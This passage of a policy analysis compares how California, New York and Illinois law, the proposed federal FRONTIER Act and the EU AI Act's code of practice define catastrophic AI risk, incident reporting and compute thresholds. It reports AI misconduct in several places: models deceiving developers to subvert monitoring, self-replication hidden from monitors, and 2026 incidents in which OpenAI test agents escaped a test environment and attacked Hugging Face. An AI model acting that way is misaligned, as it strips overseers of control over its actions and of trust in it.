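The term "expert-level" is also harder to apply than it looks, because it describes the quality of the help rather than the difference it makes. A novice whose culture keeps dying might need only a competent technician's advice to continue, so help below expert level could be decisive.

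### What developers have to report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
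- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last of these applies if a model deceives its developer during, say, a test of its coding skills, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

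The injury conditions delay the law's warnings. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that could help make nerve agents, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then, it might be impossible to connect the injury to the stolen copy.

They also help explain why the hacking of Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, since no one has reported a death or injury from it. The deception clause requires no injury, but breaking through a control does not necessarily deceive the developer.

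### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments are in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which Hochul signed in March 2026. They copy California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of incident almost word for word.

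The amendments also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's act differs from California's in two useful ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". This rulemaking power is the closest thing to an open-ended clause in the state laws. The office could conceivably require large developers to disclose how much of their research is done by AI, even though the act doesn't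 mention this. It would have to show that the rule was consistent with the act's purpose, and a developer might well sue.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition and New York's 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is that it requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such mandate in the country. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

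The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. If the developer's framework ignores a capability because it falls outside "catastrophic risk", the auditor has no reason to object.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Uniform requirements keep compliance costs low, but a danger that the California legislature overlooked in 2025 is now missing from all three laws.

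### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a co-sponsor. Congress had not passed it by early December. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse, though members could reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts California's structure and its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but changes the weapons clause in two ways. It adds cyber weapons, which closes the gap for attacks that humans direct, although the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that "is not publicly available".

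The new wording makes it easier to cover a model that gives a novice modest but decisive help, since the help no longer has to be expert-level. But it creates a difficulty when a model combines details from, say, 30 published papers into a working protocol that is not itself public. A developer could argue that this help was already publicly available, and the bill does not settle the point.

The changes to incident reporting matter more. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, and any unauthorised access to or copying of its weights, even if no one had been injured. The theft of a dangerous model would become reportable within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe it had happened. An escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack would probably become reportable on the same terms, if the model was above the compute threshold.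 The clause on deception is the same as California's, which never required an injury.

| Point | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Bill |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Same as California | Same as California | Help with CBRN or cyber weapons that is not publicly available |
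| Loss of control or theft of weights | Reportable after death or bodily injury | Same as California | Same as California | Reportable without injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable without injury | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Same as California | Same as California | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
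| Outside checks | No mandatory audit | No mandatory audit | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |

The bill's test for a large developer would cover start-ups that spend heavily before they earn much. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws. A laboratory that sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties under both, however capable its models were.

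For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill adds verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. They would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is more demanding than the one in the White House Accord, which is whether controls are "operating as intended". The verifiers would also have to issue a new report within seven days of concluding that a newly emerged capability had undermined their earlier findings. This would help the bill keep up with unexpected capabilities, but only those that bear on one of the listed kinds of catastrophe.

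Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with each renewal requiring a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

Under the same section, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. Officials would have to state their reasons in writing, and a developer could challenge a final order in court. This partly addresses critics' fear of hidden licensing under the August framework, but officials could still pressure a company by citing some other reason.

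### Persuasion, self-replication and AI research

The definitions give uneven results for three capabilities that federal directives have also handled poorly.

| Example | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot changes an election result by deceiving voters | Not covered | Not covered |
| A model acting alone cheats people out of more than $1 billion in one scheme | Catastrophic harm: "theft by false pretense" | Catastrophic harm: the same words |
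| A model copies itself to an outside server, without damage or concealment | Not reportable, because nobody is injured | Reportable: "exfiltration" of weights, "loss of control" |
| A model hides the copying from its developer's monitors | Reportable if it shows increased catastrophic risk: "deceptive techniques" | Reportable |
| AI leads most of a company's research, without any incident | Not named | Not named |

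**Persuasion** counts only when it serves another listed harm. The law treats a fraud that empties bank accounts as theft and a model's threats to get money as extortion, but it doesn't cover persuasion that only swings an election, because losing an election is neither a death nor property damage. The deception clause could cover a model that tricks its developer's staff into loosening its controls, since that clause is about deceiving the developer, but it would not cover a model that persuades them with honest arguments.

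California treats self-replication differently as a risk and as an incident. A large developer has to consider it in its risk assessments if a copy "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe. But if a model actually copies itself and nobody gets hurt, the company may have nothing to report. This seems backwards, since a harmless escape gives warning before anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act's version is better on this point.

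**Automated AI research** isn't mentioned in any of the texts. The closest provisions cover developers' internal use of their own models. California requires large developers to describe how they review risks before they use a model "extensively internally". They must also normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have similar provisions.

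A careful company might use those summaries to explain that its models now do much of its research and could build a successor that escapes control. Another company could automate the same amount of research, conclude that the work poses no foreseeable catastrophic risk, and leave the subject out. Neither would have to disclose a figure like Anthropic's 26% of research led by Claude. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop an automated research programme, but officials would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which the ordinary reporting duties might not provide.

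### The compute gap

All of these definitions depend on that of a "frontier model", a foundation model that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, the figure from the 2023 order. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all count compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes toward this threshold, as well as the original training run. A developer that pretrained a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, as in the earlier example, could therefore add almost 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations of later training before any of these duties applied. The texts do not mention compute used to generate synthetic data or to let a finished model reason for longer.

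Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, so the law doesn't cover them. That December, Anthropic also reported that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. If outside specialists get the number wrong, a regulator can't tell from public information which models the law covers and may have to rely on the developer's figure.

A state law can cover a developer without covering its most capable model, because the duties to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report incidents apply only to frontier models. If a developer trains one model above the threshold and a more capable one below it, none of these duties apply to the more capable model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller foundation models but do not require it.

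California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The findings do not address what has now happened: a leading developer's frontier models fall below the threshold because the developer has learned to train them more efficiently.

A fixed compute threshold will cover less as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2027. The law would cover the 2025 model but not an equally capable one built in 2027, even though more companies could afford to build it by then.

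By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute thresholds meet these criteria more easily than capability tests do. The legislature would still have to enact any change.

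The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirements that officials choose the level "best calculated" to include models that present catastrophic risk and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers build dangerous models with less compute, so on their own they would justify a lower threshold. If officials concluded that the right figure was 10²⁵, they could not adopt it under the bill. Obernolte and his colleagues may have wanted to protect smaller developers from a regulator that kept expanding its reach, but the revenue and spending tests already provide much of that protection.

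OpenAI's proposal to track pretraining loss would not close the gap by itself, because that measure doesn't reflect training done after pretraining. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. The scores also depend on the data and on how a developer's software divides text into tokens, so they are hard to compare across companies. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still thought the measure was better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

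A simpler fix would use the company-size tests already in these laws. A legislature could require every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI to report on its most capable models, however much compute they took. It would need a way to decide which models are the most capable, but a company usually knows this about its own products, and others could use public benchmarks to spot an implausible answer.

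### The fight over state powers

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of laws the clause targets. The bill's text is less clear because of the word "new". A developer would argue that the clause covers duties the three laws already impose, while a state would argue that it covers only later ones.

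States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for children and their control over what their agencies buy. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers who broke the federal rules.

The case for a single federal law is fairly strong. Pathogens and computer worms can spread across state borders, and federal agencies hold the classified knowledge needed to judge the worst risks. Unlike the three state laws, the bill would also give officials explicit power to stop a dangerous model.

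Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit, which makes the usual complaint about a patchwork of state rules less convincing in this area. All three state laws also provide a less drastic way to avoid duplication, by allowing officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of some or all of the state's own requirements. Illinois requires that the federal standard include independent audits.

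Pritzker defended state action by saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. That argument would be much weaker if Congress passed a good law.

The details of section 9 give the states better reasons to object. The bill's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its ban on state rules refers to any "AI model". A state therefore could not require a developer to disclose the catastrophic risks of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the federal law would not require it either. The same would be true of most of the Claude models released in 2026.

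If courts read section 9 as its sponsors do, the bill could also create a gap by ending California's duties months before their federal replacements begin. The bill sets no delay for the ban on state rules, but it would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. A clause that kept state rules in force until the federal ones began would close this gap.

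Section 9 might also leave California able to limit automated AI research but unable to collect the information it would need to enforce the limit. California officials have proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The bill does not clearly forbid a cap, because a cap is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But it would forbid a rule requiring companies to disclose, as evidence of catastrophic risk, how much research their models do.

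### Wider bills and the problem of measurement

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covers a much longer list of risks. It would require developers to put advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The list includes loss of control, weapons use by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", meaning a model's attempts to deceive its operators or subvert oversight. It also includes damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, which no test of a single model can measure well. The bill also uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would apply to the same narrow group of models.

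Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the Sanders bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

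A common objection to both approaches is that there are no agreed tests for loss of control or self-improvement. It is unclear what result would show that people can no longer correct a model, or at what point AI assistance with research becomes self-improvement. Even a figure like Anthropic's 26% depends on how a company divides up the work, so another company might report 10% or 50% for the same level of automation.

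The objection is strong against a criminal ban, because developers need to know in advance what would send them to prison, but it is weaker against a duty to report. Companies could disclose the share of research their models lead and explain how they calculated it, and regulators could compare the methods before setting a standard. The FRONTIER Act falls between a criminal ban and a simple duty to report, and it needs more work. It requires developers to report loss of control but does not define the term, and those that miss the deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day. For example, if a company's test agent submitted a form to the wrong website, the company would have 72 hours to decide whether that counted as loss of control.

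## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, five months before California's, and cover models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

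The Act's articles set a legal test called systemic risk but name almost no capabilities. One of the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) gives examples of what might meet the test. A voluntary code of practice supplies the list that companies work with.

### Systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
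- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Harm to fundamental rights or society can be enough, so a chatbot that swings an election by deceiving voters could qualify, although the American state laws would not cover it.

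The first condition is odd because it compares a model with its rivals. Instructions for a nerve agent are just as dangerous when fifty models can supply them as when only one can, but with fifty, the risk may no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) softens this condition a little by accepting that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

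Under Article 51, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

That threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under Recital 111, compute used for fine-tuning counts towards it, as it does under the American laws. So does compute used to generate synthetic data, which the American laws don't mention. Crossing the EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can contest it by showing from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

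Once a model has this status, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it (including by attacking it to find flaws), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

### The examples in recital 110

Recital 110 begins with broad harms, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. It then lists subjects that "international approaches" had identified:

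- deliberate misuse, and problems of control over models that do not follow human intent;
- CBRN weapons, including lower barriers to making or acquiring them;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community.

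Much of this wording comes almost unchanged from the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries issued in October 2023, the same month as Biden's executive order. The list overlaps heavily with the order, but EU lawmakers also included disinformation and the training of other models, which the order's lists for developers left out. "Training other models" is also broader than the corresponding item in Biden's 2024 memorandum, which covered only the creation of dangerous models. Read literally, the EU's phrase covers the routine practice of using a large model to train a smaller one.

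A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties, so a company could not break recital 110 by failing to test for self-replication. Article 56 provides for a code of practice to turn the recital's examples into instructions.

### The four specified risks

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, after the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had selected them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern general-purpose models broadly. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk, and its Appendix 1 names four risks that every signatory must assess:

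- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could do.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
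- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The cyber item covers attacks that people direct, which California's definition appears to omit. The weapons item covers help to experts as well as novices, because a trained virologist faces few barriers but might still use a model to make a pathogen more dangerous. Manipulation is the largest addition compared with the American lists. This item is separate from Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain manipulative AI systems.

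For each of the four, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present abilities. In a hypothetical scheme for hacking, the first tier might be exploiting known flaws in a small company's network, and the second might be finding unknown flaws in power-grid software. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and commits to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

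As in California, the company chooses where to set the tiers. But the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and a report on each model before its release, and it can run its own tests if it doubts the company's judgment. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

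### Why the capabilities are "sources" of risk

Appendix 1 also lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other factors. The capabilities include long-horizon planning, self-replication, evading human oversight, knowing when a test is under way, and automating AI research. The propensities include discriminatory bias, power-seeking, "colluding" with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person. The other factors include the number of users and how easily someone could steal the model or remove its safeguards.

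The chapter calls all of these sources of systemic risk, meaning factors that might give rise to it alone or in combination.

| Subject | Place in Appendix 1 |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specified risk and listed capability |
| Offensive cyber capability | Specified risk and listed capability |
| Manipulation | Specified risk and listed capability |
| Self-replication | Listed capability and possible cause of loss of control |
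| Automated AI research | Listed capability; "autonomously creating or improving AI models" is a possible cause of loss of control |
| Deception of overseers | Listed capability and possible cause of loss of control |
| Long-horizon planning | Listed capability |
| Discrimination | Listed propensity and example to consider when looking for further risks |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an earlier version published in December 2024, explains this choice by noting that many of the listed capabilities are also useful and that a model that has them does not necessarily pose a systemic risk. Organising an 18-month clinical trial takes the same planning skill as organising a long ransomware campaign. If planning were a specified risk, every developer would have to set a limit on an ability that most of its customers want.

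Treating planning as a source of risk also helps account for combinations of capabilities, which a plain list tends to miss. A company assessing cyber offence has to consider what its model could do by combining hacking, planning and unsupervised work, even if none of these abilities is alarming by itself.

The disadvantage is that no signatory has to set a separate tier for self-replication or for automated AI research. It can cover both in a single assessment of loss of control, where a weak test of one might go unnoticed. The distinction between risks and sources of risk also isn't purely logical. Hacking skill is useful to defenders, yet the drafters made cyber offence a specified risk by describing the attacks it could enable, and they could have described uncontrolled copying in the same way. They probably treated the two differently because they thought cyber offence had more evidence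 and international agreement behind it.

### Looking for further risks

The four specified risks are a minimum, and signatories must also look for others under Measure 2.1 of the chapter. They start from five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and draw on examples that include privacy, discrimination, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. They then examine the nature and sources of each possible risk and decide which ones are systemic.

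The words "such as" in Biden's order might have extended it to a model that could crash a stock exchange, but the order gave developers no procedure for assessing that risk. The code of practice gives its signatories one. A signatory would find economic security among the code's examples and would consider sources of risk such as tool use and planning. It would then ask whether the danger comes from abilities that only the most advanced models have, whether the impact on the EU market would be significant, and whether it could spread at scale. If the answers were yes, the company would have to analyse the risk and decide how much of it was acceptable.

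The chapter also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. But each company answers the questions about its own model, so a company that does not want to find a fifth risk can easily argue that a candidate fails one of the conditions.

### How six risks became four

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, according to summaries by two law firms, DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* and Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*. The second draft listed five. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) listed the four that remained.

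| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed, with persuasion | "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation" |
| Loss of control | Listed | "Loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
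| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, if illegal | Among other risks to consider | Among examples to consider |

The second draft explains how the drafters chose risks. They began with the legal definition and asked whether harm could happen quickly, cascade, be hard to reverse or be caused by a few people. They also asked whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. Well-known dangers are more likely to pass these practical tests. CBRN weapons and hacking pass them easily, which helps explain why both appear in every version.

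The AI Office collected written comments between drafts, 354 on the first and 336 on the second. Some changes were small. For example, the drafters restored the term "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer than "loss of human oversight".

### What happened to automated AI research

The code stopped listing automated AI research separately in December 2024. The second draft still described the danger of models that "could greatly accelerate" research and lead to unpredictable new models with systemic risk. In the final text, the concern is that a model might create or improve AI systems autonomously and people might lose control as a result.

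The difference matters for what AI companies are doing now. If a laboratory's models doubled the pace of its research while staff still approved every training run, regulators and safety testers could fall far behind, which was the concern raised in the second draft. But people could still direct and shut down each model, so the laboratory could reasonably conclude that it had no loss of control to report. It would have to consider research automation as a source of risk, but it could choose whether to treat the acceleration as a further systemic risk.

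The drafters give no specific reason for the merger in their note on the changes. They do say that capabilities are not risks in themselves, which is true of automated research, since the harm depends on what the research produces. That is a fair argument for moving it, but a weak one for dropping the reference to speed, because speed can itself lead to harm. The critics of the third draft quoted below argued about discrimination and whether loss of control belonged on the list at all, and did not take up this point.

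### The argument over discrimination

The drafters defended removing discrimination from the list, saying that they wanted it to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities and thought other laws dealt better with the rest. They cited the Act's own rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act (on online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (on dominant technology companies).

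The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both. The civil-liberties group points out that the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and that recital 110 mentions bias. It also cites research showing that as models grew larger, they understood African-American English better but could become more prejudiced against its speakers. This suggests that discrimination can worsen as capabilities improve.

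The group's reply about other laws is the stronger of its two arguments. The risk-assessment duties of the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, not to the models they are built on. An employer that buys a recruitment tool has to use it responsibly, but neither the employer nor the toolmaker can easily retrain a model that OpenAI or Google built.

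The drafters had the stronger argument about the definition. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. The dialect research shows that discrimination can grow with scale, but not that it is specific to frontier models, since small, old models discriminate too.

Other organisations also protested, in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that the third draft also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center's European branch, told Euronews (2025) that dealing with the most serious risks to fundamental rights would now be optional.

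They won a small concession in the final chapter, which adds two sources of risk: capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and a model's disregard for such rights. Discrimination itself stayed off the compulsory list. When enforcement began, the Commission described the duties more broadly, naming threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

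### The argument for a shorter list

Hugging Face wanted to cut the compulsory list further. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable but objected to the other three items. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models, saw no convincing evidence that advanced models played a major part in online misinformation, and called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

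It argued on practical grounds that there was no scientific consensus on how to assess these risks. A large company could produce some test results and present them as diligence, but a small team releasing open models could not afford to. It suggested moving the disputed risks to the optional list, at least until the first review of the code.

The objection about cost is reasonable, and the final chapter allows simplified compliance for smaller companies. The argument from missing evidence is weaker, because developers who follow the code have to find out whether a new model is dangerous, and a study of older models cannot show that. The following year, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An escape from a test environment is not a complete loss of control if staff can still shut the agents down, but it shows that the hazard is real.

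### Ways to extend the scope

The EU has more ways to fill gaps than any of the American instruments provide, and they work at different speeds.

**Notices to companies** are the quickest. When signatories look for further risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. If a new kind of model turned out to be good at sabotaging satellites, the office could publish a warning without anyone amending the code. Every signatory would have to consider the warning, though not necessarily agree with it. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests they are inadequate.

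Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Commission a **"qualified alert"** if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk. An alert doesn't have to fit any list of capabilities, so the panel can also use it for capabilities that nobody foresaw.

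The Commission can designate models even if they fall below the compute threshold. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include a model's size and data, autonomy, access to tools, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission could thus cover a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which no regulator could do under the American state laws. It can also update the criteria.

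**Changing the threshold** requires a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission adopts and that Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 allows the Commission to raise or lower the threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its figure. The code's chairs wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and they warned on publication that hundreds of models might soon pass 10²⁵ operations. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it, as with the American threshold. A single figure can't address both concerns, and the chairs suggested adding thresholds based on capability.

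**Reviewing the code** is the only way to add a fifth specified risk. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first around July 2027. They also recommended emergency updates in rare cases, which the third draft limited to imminent, large-scale and irreversible harm. That draft also noted that signatories would have to sign any update, so a company that disliked a new risk could decline to sign.

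None of these methods changes the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Only the EU's legislators can amend that.

### Who signed

The code's first signatories, in the summer of 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the first signatories either.

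Signing the code of practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission (2025), developers can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and show the AI Office by other means that it does.

Meta was right that the code is more demanding than the Act's articles in places. For instance, the chapter explicitly commits signatories to using independent evaluators, while Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who must do it. But refusing to sign may not gain Meta much. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself. If the Commission enforces that view, the code's terms will apply in practice to companies that never signed it.

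### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, restrict their sale in the EU and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's chairs had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit.

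The office has outside help from the 60-member scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes.

The AI Office's first formal step was to send requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, on copyright and paperwork, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

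The testing incidents of 2026 moved the office's attention to loss of control. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October, and that month the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had occurred in Europe. ECO describes the attack on Hugging Face as the work of more than 700 agents, generated by two OpenAI models.

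Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a problem for every method of extending the code that relies on incidents. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, even if nobody has been hurt. That rule is better than California's, but the five days start only when the company notices the breach.

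The office has also begun to follow automated AI research. In November, the office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, a body of business and civil-society representatives, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The review could lead the office to issue guidance on automated AI research, but it puts no duty on companies by itself.

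It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not apply to models still being tested. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face as an example.

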